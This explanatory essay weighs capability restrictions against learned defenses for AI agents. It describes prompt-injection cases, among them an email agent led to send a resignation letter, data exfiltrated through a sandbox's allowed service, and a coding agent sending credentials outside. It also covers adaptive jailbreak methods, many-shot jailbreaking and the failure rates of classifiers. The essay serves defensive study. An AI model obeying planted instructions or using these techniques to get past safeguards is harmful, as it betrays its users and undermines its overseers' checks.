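# When restricting an AI model's capabilities is the right safety choice

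## What is a capability restriction, and how does it differ from a learned defense?

A capability restriction, or cap, limits what an AI system is able to do, regardless of what it is asked or inclined to do. Developers can use caps when people could misuse a system or trick it into causing harm. The main alternative is a learned defense, which relies on the judgment of a trained model, either the system itself or a second model that checks its work.

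Such an assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, email or a code runner. It has to read whatever arrives in the inbox, including messages from strangers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an automated attacker, built by the company to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser's agent, put a message with hidden instructions into a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the hidden instructions and instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

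OpenAI's main remedy was to train the agent's model against attacks its own attacker had found, so that the model would ignore planted instructions more reliably. It gave the new version to all Atlas users. A capability restriction would have removed the agent's ability to send email. The agent could still mistake the planted message for an order and write the same letter, but the letter would stay in the drafts folder until the user found it. The drawback is that users who want the agent to answer their mail would have to send every reply themselves.

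Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account of the limits the company puts on its agents, makes the same distinction. Training and similar measures shape what an agent "tends to do", while limits on the agent's environment determine what it can reach.

### Why a learned defense works by probability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from those so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email reach it as a single stream of tokens. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that nothing inside the model separates text it should obey from text it should only read. SQL injection, an older attack in which an intruder slips a command into a data field, has a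 real cure because database software can keep commands and data apart. Prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, may never have one.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who finds an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Training can make jailbreaks and prompt injections much less likely to succeed, but it cannot rule them out. OpenAI chose training to defend Atlas, yet it expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, just as nobody has fully solved scams aimed at people.

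Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks the harmful ones. A classifier is also a learned defense, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Anthropic has one that approves or blocks the commands its coding agent tries to run. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of overeager ones, which go beyond what the user wanted. A stricter setting would normally catch more overeager commands but also block more harmless ones. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is the typical drawback of a learned defense that is set to be cautious.

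Small miss rates also add up over repeated attempts. If a defense misses a share *p* of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent. A failed attack may fail again when repeated, and an attacker who learns from each failure may have a much higher chance of success than the formula gives.

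Judgment does have one advantage over any cap. A cap on sending blocks both a resignation letter that the user asked for and one that a stranger planted, and telling them apart requires assessing the message's content and circumstances.

### When a cap is a firm limit

A capability restriction does not depend on judging anyone's intentions. Anthropic's engineers point out that passwords cannot leak from an agent's environment if they never enter it, whether the cause would have been a careless user, a model improvising its way to a goal or an outside attacker. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage a system could do if every softer safeguard failed. Capability restrictions reduce that damage, while learned defenses make a failure less likely.

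This holds only if the restriction covers every route to the harm. Suppose the email assistant has no send function but can still open web pages. It could pass private text to an outsider through a web request, an image it loads, or a link it offers the user to click. The software developer Willison, who has written about this problem since 2022, calls the ways for a tool to pass data out "almost limitless".

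Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on a user's computer. The agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which it could contact only a short list of internet destinations. The list included Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it. An outside party then showed the company that a user's files could be sent out through that service. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the engineers wrote. They concluded that approving a destination means granting every function the agent can reach there.

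*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out two design rules that also apply to AI agents. The first, complete mediation, is to check every access to every object. The second is to start a system with no access and add permissions, rather than start with full access and add prohibitions. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that if a designer forgets a permission, some legitimate task fails and somebody complains, but nobody notices a forgotten prohibition because everything keeps working. For the email assistant, this means a short list of permitted actions, since a rule against "sending" will miss whatever the designer did not think of as sending.

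Saltzer and Schroeder also described security as a negative requirement, meaning that the designer has to show that no unauthorized use is possible. They warned that a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around it, and this applies to caps in particular. If a cap prevents an assistant from sending anything, a message that a stranger wrote for the purpose can still lead it to give its user a false summary of the inbox. The user may then act on that summary, and the cap does not limit the resulting harm.

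### Five places for a cap

A developer can put a cap at any of five points between what a model learns and the person who uses it.

| Place | What the cap limits | Example for an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the model has learned | The training data holds nothing on writing malicious software |
| Input | What the model reads, and how much | The assistant sees only mail from the user's contacts |
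| Tools | What actions the system can take | The assistant can read and draft but not send |
| Output | What the system can return | The assistant returns short plain text, without links or images |
| Access | Who may use the system | Only staff with verified accounts can open it |

Developers can cap a model's knowledge by leaving harmful material out of its training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and finds the method promising, with qualifications. It seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The datasets are also so large that developers can hardly be sure they have found all the harmful material. And some knowledge that could aid an attacker is very useful to honest users. For example, the coding ability that lets a model help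 a company build software also lets it help with a cyberattack. Skills that serve both protection and attack, such as finding software flaws, are called dual-use skills.

A developer can restrict a model's input by limiting its context window, the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once, to less than the model could handle, or by keeping out whole kinds of material. Limits on input and on tools can also depend on each other. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that a model reading material from some party should have no more privileges than that party would. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not have access to a company's payment system, because the company would not give the stranger that access.

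Restricting access is the bluntest of the five. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to ship its model Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too extensive. The company expects to release models of similar ability more widely once defenders have strengthened critical systems and safeguards have matured.

All of these caps except the one on knowledge usually depend on the software and accounts around a model. They disappear if the developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because whoever runs it can leave out the surrounding software. A gap in the model's knowledge remains in the released parameters, though a determined person can try to fill it with further training.

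### Borderline cases

One way to sort unclear cases is to ask whether the limit would still hold if an attack had completely subverted the model's judgment. A rule in ordinary software that strips every link from an assistant's replies would still hold, so it is a capability restriction. A classifier that reads the replies and removes suspicious links sits at the same point in the system and may usually work as well, but it is a learned defense because an attacker can fool it too.

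"Unlearning" is further training that aims to remove an ability or piece of knowledge from a finished model. It is harder to classify as either a capability restriction or a learned defense. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which additional training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect, which suggests that the knowledge was still there in some form. A person who can only type questions into a company's website cannot do that retraining, so for them unlearning may come close to a capability restriction. It offers little protection against anyone who holds the model's parameters. Filtering the data before training appears to hold up better in open-weight models, though here too Bengio and colleagues call the available techniques immature.

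Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose something different again. They object that refusal training and output filters leave the underlying ability in the model, where some input may still call it up. Their alternative reduces the computation that the model can perform on a given request. A language model does much of its work by multiplying its input by large tables of numbers, or matrices. The researchers replace a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*, and let the operator choose a number *g*, so that the model uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

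W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here each term multiplies one column of *B* by the matching row of *A*. At the highest setting, the model performs its full computation. At lower settings, it cannot perform some computations, whatever the prompt. The operator can change the setting for each request without altering the stored model. In experiments, the researchers could suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to its other abilities.

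That is a real cap, and an unusually reversible one. But something has to choose *g* for each request, and the researchers suggest using signals such as the user's role or the apparent risk of the request. Ordinary software can check a user's role. If a trained model estimates the risk, however, a learned judgment decides when the cap applies, and an attacker who fools the risk estimate gets access to the full model.

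### Where the idea comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder also gave computer security its standard argument for caps, the principle of least privilege. Each program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. They expected errors, and the principle limits the damage when one happens. It also leaves fewer programs to inspect after a misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies the principle to AI agents. One of its examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

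Chemical engineers came to a similar view through accidents. After an explosion at Flixborough in England, the safety adviser Trevor Kletz wrote a 1978 article titled "What you Don't Have, Can't Leak" (*Trevor Kletz*, The Chemical Engineer). The field that grew from it is called inherently safer design. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, sorts safety measures into four kinds and illustrates them with a lawn mower. An inherent measure removes the hazard, for example by replacing the mower with a string trimmer, which has no blade. A passive measure, such as the metal deck over the blade, protects by being there. An active measure, such as the switch that stops the blade when the operator lets go, has to detect a problem and respond. A procedural measure relies on people, such as an operator trained to wear steel-toed shoes. Hendershot considers inherent measures usually the most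 reliable, followed by passive, active and procedural ones.

An email assistant that cannot send email belongs near the top of that order. A classifier is an active measure, and a model with refusal training is much like the trained operator.

The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five responses to a workplace hazard: eliminate it, substitute something safer, put engineering controls between it and the worker, change working practices, and, last, hand out protective equipment. The first three work better because they require little from workers, though elimination and substitution can be the hardest to add to a process that is already running. The agency puts limiting access to dangerous machinery in the fourth group, working practices. A cap on who may use an AI system belongs there too, because it leaves the dangerous ability intact and depends on somebody checking identities properly.

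None of these fields matches AI exactly. Unlike a solvent, an attacker adapts to safety measures. Hendershot's caution about side effects applies more directly. Replacing a flammable solvent with high-pressure carbon dioxide removes the fire hazard but introduces a pressure hazard, so a design is safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Similarly, an assistant without web access cannot leak mail through a web page, but it also cannot look up whether a suspicious invoice comes from a real company.

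The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction for AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with machines far more capable than people in mind. Capability control limits an AI so that it cannot threaten people "whatever its motivations might be", as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) puts it. Motivation selection tries to give the AI harmless motives. Capability control includes more than caps. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists boxing (cutting the AI off from the world), stunting (limiting its faculties or information), incentives, and tripwires that shut the system down if it crosses a set limit. Boxing and stunting are caps, but incentives influence what the AI chooses to do, and a tripwire responds only after the AI has done something.

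Bostrom recognized that it is hard to set a cap at a level where the system is safe and still useful. The reading guide adds that restricting an AI may help only until someone less careful builds an unrestricted one. This may be too pessimistic, according to the guide, because a restricted system might be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, or might help bring about a more stable situation.

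Most developers will use both capability restrictions and learned defenses, and must decide how much to rely on each. The decision depends on reliability, reversibility, competitive pressure and harm to users. Reliability is how often a measure prevents the harm, including when someone is trying to defeat it. Reversibility is whether the developer can lift a restriction later, and whether the harm could be undone. Competitive pressure matters because customers and attackers who meet a restriction can switch to another system. Restrictions harm users when the honest majority lose a function because a few people would abuse it or because a stranger could exploit it by sending an email.

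## How well do learned defenses hold against determined attackers?

Developers usually report the strength of a learned defense as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The rate depends on the attacker as much as on the defense. A defense can stop nearly every attack on a published list and still fail against someone who has studied how it works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts to defeat the particular defense in place. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

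### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The team used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a prompt would help the attack succeed. Reinforcement learning trains another model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeed. Search methods generate many candidates and build on the best ones. For the fourth family, human attacks, the team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defense, the team picked the method it thought most likely to work.

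| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate classifier | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
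| A hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Training on known attacks seems to have taught the model to resist those attacks, but attackers can write new ones. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless material.

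On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared people with automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, counted as a group, succeeded every time. A single contestant would have done worse, but a popular AI product also faces many attackers.

The study has limits that matter for a developer. It gave attackers as much computing power as they needed and did not measure how much a successful attack required. The search attack on the classifiers used the confidence score from each attempt, which a commercial service need not reveal. No provider was watching for repeated failures and closing accounts. Benchmarks also varied between defenses, so the attack success rates cannot be used to rank them. Most of the 12 defenses were research prototypes. All 12 depend on a model's judgment, so the results give no evidence about capability restrictions.

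### The best case for a learned defense

Anthropic's weapons filters, which were not among the 12, have resisted attacks much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The developers write a "constitution" that sets out harmful and permissible kinds of content, and use it to generate large amounts of artificial data for training two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated. The answer classifier also stops many instances of many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on very long prompts. This version needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

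Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later build of that system and then replaced it. They paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In 695,000 queries, the testers found 13 such vulnerabilities, four of which worked on all eight questions.

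The replacement judges each answer together with the prompt that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. To reduce computing, it starts with a linear probe, a simple calculation on signals the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The whole system needs about 3.5% of the computing the older pair of classifiers needed, and in a month of real traffic it flagged 0.05% of queries.

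Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving in cost. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers may also have missed a universal jailbreak. Paid testers found none in an intermediate version, but experts working outside the bounty program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

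Even so, most would-be abusers won't put in 30 hours of skilled work, and those who do may get poor answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers note that other attacks may degrade the answers less.

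Anthropic relies on such safeguards for its most capable public model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and the cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable allow the company to offer it to everyone. Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. A researcher later publicly claimed to have broken that model's protections. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. This may well be right, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

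Protection is weaker across the wider range of harmful requests. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three models checked each apparent success. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost no effect, but the best adaptive method got Claude Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests.

### Prompt injection figures from 2026

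Progress against prompt injection has been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites results from the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of about 0.1% after one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

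Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), published on September 1, 2026, gives newer figures for a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public contests. The attack success rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. For the best model from another company, it was 9.2% after 15.

The same system card warns against relying on fixed tests, and its results with adaptive attackers support this warning. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. Adding probes that inspect what the agent reads cut the rate to 18.21%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in every scenario.

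Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because a real attacker can rarely practice on the exact task and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Both points are fair, but the increase from 2.68% to 90.93% came from the attacker, and a developer who had seen only the 2.68% figure would have thought Opus 5 quite safe.

One learned defense can undermine another. Fable 5.1 has a cybersecurity classifier meant to prevent misuse, and when it flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the classifier was sending the agent's work to a model that was easier to trick.

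Results also vary by task. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with added safeguards. Fable 5.1 did far better at computer use in September, when attackers succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, although the attacker may have changed since February.

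For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. The result is impressive, but the sample is small. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the usual 95% bound, roughly three divided by the number of trials). Fable 5.1 with its full safeguards also had no failures in 110 browser scenarios, but the testers had developed those attacks against the older Opus 4.7.

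Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic also gave its cybersecurity classifiers a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms.

### What repetition does to a small failure rate

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.1% success rate per attempt would have a chance of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The measured figure for Opus 4.7 is lower, at 5 to 6%, probably because 0.1% is an average over tasks that are not equally vulnerable.

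Suppose that one task in 20 has a weakness that an attack exploits 2% of the time, and that the other 19 are completely safe. The average success rate is 0.1% per try. With 100 tries at each task, the attacker has an 87% chance of breaking the weak one and no chance of breaking the others. The average success rate over all 20 tasks is then 4.3%, and more tries can never raise it above 5%.

Opus 4.5 fits this pattern. If attempts were independent, its 4.7% attack success rate on a single attempt would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The gap is even wider for Fable 5.1 in the coding test with the weaker attacker. With probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in only 18.

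This only partly helps the defender, because an attacker who can choose the target will look for the weak task, where the rate is 2% rather than 0.1%. The attacker may also learn from each failure, but in the Opus 4.7 test, differences in vulnerability between tasks apparently had a larger effect than any such learning.

If attempts resemble those in the test, a 0.1% failure rate means about 1,000 successful attacks in a million attempts on average. Dependence between attempts changes how the successes cluster, but not their expected number. To keep the chance of even one success in a million independent attempts below 1%, a defense would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Showing that by testing would take about 300 million attempts without a failure, far more than any of the tests above.

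### What the impossibility theorems cover

Two sets of theorems put formal limits on some learned defenses. Both are narrower than their titles suggest.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that sit outside a model. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts. It holds under these conditions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it guards and cannot see the model's internal workings.
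- It has to let ordinary prompts through, and there are many different ordinary prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut.

Under those conditions, for some models, no such filter can tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Roughly, a harmful request can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. A companion theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, including filters that use more computing than the model. It shows that for any model there is another model, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's harmless ones.

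The theorems prove that filtering must fail for some models, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they build for the main theorem may behave in a contrived way. The result about filtering answers also depends on a specially chosen standard of harm. Where harm is easy to recognize, filtering answers is easy too. The theorems don't cover refusal training, because it changes the model itself. They also don't cover filters with access to the model's internals, such as the probe in Anthropic's newer weapons filter. The older classifier, which read only prompts, is much closer to what the main theorem describes, but nobody has shown that Claude is one of the models for which filtering must fail.

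Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, considered a defense that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. Let *f*(*x*) be a score for how dangerous the model's response to prompt *x* is, and let τ be the threshold below which a prompt counts as safe. The defense turns *x* into *D*(*x*). One would like it to have three properties:

- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
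- Usefulness: safe prompts pass unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
- Completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for all *x*.

The researchers proved that no defense can have all three, and they checked the proof with the software Lean. The theorem assumes that *f* is also continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

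A simple example shows why. Suppose prompts are rated for danger on a continuous scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The defense has to leave every prompt below 5 unchanged, including those at 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999. Because its output cannot change abruptly, it also has to leave a prompt at 5 unchanged, even though 5 is not below the threshold.

This guarantees only a mild failure, since the prompt that gets through sits exactly on the threshold. Plainly dangerous prompts get through only if, in some direction, danger also rises faster than the rewriting can reduce it. Real text is made of separate tokens and doesn't form a continuous space, but Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete defense must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite and so lose information. Few people would object to that loss if, for example, a system turned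 every request for a bomb recipe into the same harmless prompt.

The trilemma does not apply to refusal training, changes to the model's design, filters on answers, human review or a classifier that blocks a prompt. The paper's introduction lists input classifiers among its targets, but its scope statement exempts those that make a yes-or-no decision. The trilemma does not cover most of the defenses in this section, so the measured failures are better evidence against relying on learned defenses than the theorems are.

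Both results require that harmless prompts get through. A capability restriction does not meet this requirement, because it blocks harmless requests along with harmful ones.

### When a small failure rate is acceptable

For accidents and common misuse, a developer can reasonably judge a learned defense by its average success rate. The expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage each one does, so a defense that stops 99% of attempts removes most of it. An agent that is about to delete the wrong folder by mistake isn't looking for ways around the classifier, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a fair guide to future failures, provided that the tasks stay much the same.

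When one successful attack would be a disaster, a developer needs to know the chance of even one success among everyone who will ever try, rather than the average success rate. A model that refuses 999 requests can still cause a disaster if the next person gets working help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Testing can seldom show that the chance of this is small enough.

The price of another attempt matters as well. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads with probability *d* to the provider catching the attacker and shutting them out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

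*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

With *p* at 0.1% and *d* at 5%, that comes to about 2%. If the provider never catches anyone, the attacker's chance of success is 100%, because they can keep trying until an attempt works. A modest classifier backed by good detection can therefore protect better than a strong one that allows unlimited attempts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a banned attacker cannot come back under another name, which is often optimistic.

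Sometimes a learned defense has almost nothing to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. The agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the legitimate user, so nothing about them looked out of place. The company concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of its reach, would have stopped the attack.

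Prompt injection by email is easy to attempt many times and hard to detect. The sender needs no account with the AI provider, and, as Anthropic notes, the same message can go to a thousand inboxes. If assistants read it in a million inboxes and 0.1% of them obeyed, the attacker would control about a thousand assistants. Those assistants might empty a thousand accounts if they could make payments, but would produce only odd drafts if drafting was all they could do.

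## Does a shorter context or conversation make a model safer?

A developer can limit length by giving the model a smaller context window or by ending each conversation after a set number of exchanges. Ordinary software can enforce either limit by counting, so an attacker cannot remove it by persuading the model. Either limit improves safety only to the extent that the danger comes from length. Researchers have measured this most closely for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that became practical when context windows grew in 2023.

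### The many-shot power law

At the start of 2023, a context window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay. A year later, some held a million or more. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested long prompts that contained many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently got it to comply. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 examples were enough to bring out the harmful answers in all five models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

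The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its parameters. Success rises with the number of examples according to a power law:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

- *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and *E* is the average over many requests. The left side is high when the attack rarely works and falls toward zero as success becomes certain.
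- *n* is the number of examples in the prompt.
- *C* measures the model's resistance when the prompt holds few examples.
- *α* (alpha) is the speed at which further examples wear that resistance down.
- *K* is a floor. If it is above zero, the typical success probability can never exceed e^(−K), however long the prompt.

The table below is an illustration with invented values, α = 0.5 and K = 0. It shows the typical chance of success, e^(−C/√n), calculated by exponentiating the average log probability.

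| Examples in the prompt | Typical success, C = 8 | Typical success, C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |

In the experiments, ordinary safety training raised *C* without lowering *α*, which corresponds to moving from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. A developer who tested only short prompts would see a large improvement, from 2% to 0.03%, but an attacker can undo it by using four times as many examples. Anil and colleagues also trained models specifically to resist the attack, with the same result. Larger models tended to have a higher *α*, so adding examples made the attack effective faster on the models whose misuse could do the most damage.

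A cap on length limits *n*. If the window in the illustration holds only 16 examples, the attack's success rate can't rise above 14%, or 2% for the model with the higher *C*. Training that only increases the number of examples an attack needs can therefore be enough if the cap prevents the attacker from supplying that many. Anil and colleagues accept that such training might suffice for models with a bounded window.

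### How short would the cap have to be?

Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) says the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely is to limit the context window. But the company preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs.

Limiting the context window prevents many-shot jailbreaking "entirely" only if the window is very short. Llama 2, one of the five models, could read just 4,096 tokens, but the attack still worked on the yes-or-no questions because those examples are short. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested a small Llama 3.1 model with an 8,192-token window, which had room for about 48 examples. When the examples showed an assistant insulting its user, an AI judge rated only 4% of the model's replies appropriate. When they showed answers to harmful questions, it rated 56% to 79% appropriate,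 depending on the set of questions. Four insulting examples, which take up about 500 tokens at most, lowered the share of appropriate replies to 58%, and hardly any assistant would be useful with a limit below that.

Attackers can also make a short prompt more effective by combining jailbreaks. When Anil and colleagues added another published jailbreak to their attack, harmful answers became more likely at every length they tried. In the illustration, suppose the second attack lowers *C* from 8 to 4. Success at 16 examples then rises from 14% to 37%, so a cap based on the plain attack alone would be too high.

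*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger but partial support for a cap. It tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than content. Harmless text weakened the Llama models' refusals at least as much as harmful examples did, so a limit on length would address a problem that a filter for harmful examples would miss. Attack success rose sharply near the maximum length. But when the prompt also contained a malicious instruction, most models had an earlier weak point at only 512 to 1,024 tokens, which a moderate cap would not have removed.

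### What users lose

The attack works because a model learns from the examples in its prompt, and a short context window limits that learning for ordinary tasks too. Anil and colleagues found that performance on ordinary tasks, such as answering trivia and logic questions, improves with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law as the attack's effectiveness.

Giving a model more examples in its context can make it much more accurate. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window could sort short texts, such as bank customers' questions, into categories. Increasing the number of examples from ten to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also gain on harder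 work. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one such model scored 73% on geometry problems when given 128 worked solutions, up from 66% with 16. Models without that kind of reasoning often did worse with more solutions.

The benefit of more examples is much smaller for strong models on familiar tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance leveled off early on one of the sorting tasks in the study by Bertsch and colleagues. In tests for *MachineLearningLM* (2025), GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7% in accuracy when the number of examples rose from eight to 512, and o3-mini gained about 1.8%. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports no improvement on general mathematics and science tests when the number rose from eight to several hundred.

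Choosing examples carefully can make up for some of the lost context length. On the bank customers' questions, Llama 2 with its original 4,000-token window scored 56% with randomly chosen examples. The same model scored 93% when software picked the examples most relevant to each question, compared with 88% for the 80,000-token version with random examples. A cap on context length would therefore have reduced accuracy on the bank's questions very little.

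Someone who needs a model to compare two long contracts or trace a fault through a large program has no such substitute, because the material itself is long. Agents also need a long context window, because their instructions, the files they open and the results of their earlier actions all take up space in it. A tight limit would make them lose track of their work. A general cap would hurt these uses more than it would hurt prompts with hundreds of examples.

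### Narrower ways to stop the attack

Anthropic had more success with methods that screen and modify a prompt before the model reads it. In one test, which used 205 examples and requests involving deception, placing a warning to the model before and after the user's text cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead cut it only to 54%.

Unlike a cap, a warning leaves the context window at full size, and it adds only a few dozen tokens. But it is a learned defense, so it works only if the model follows it, and the 2% figure came from an attack that nobody had adapted to get around the warning. Anil and colleagues left open how much the warning would reduce the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

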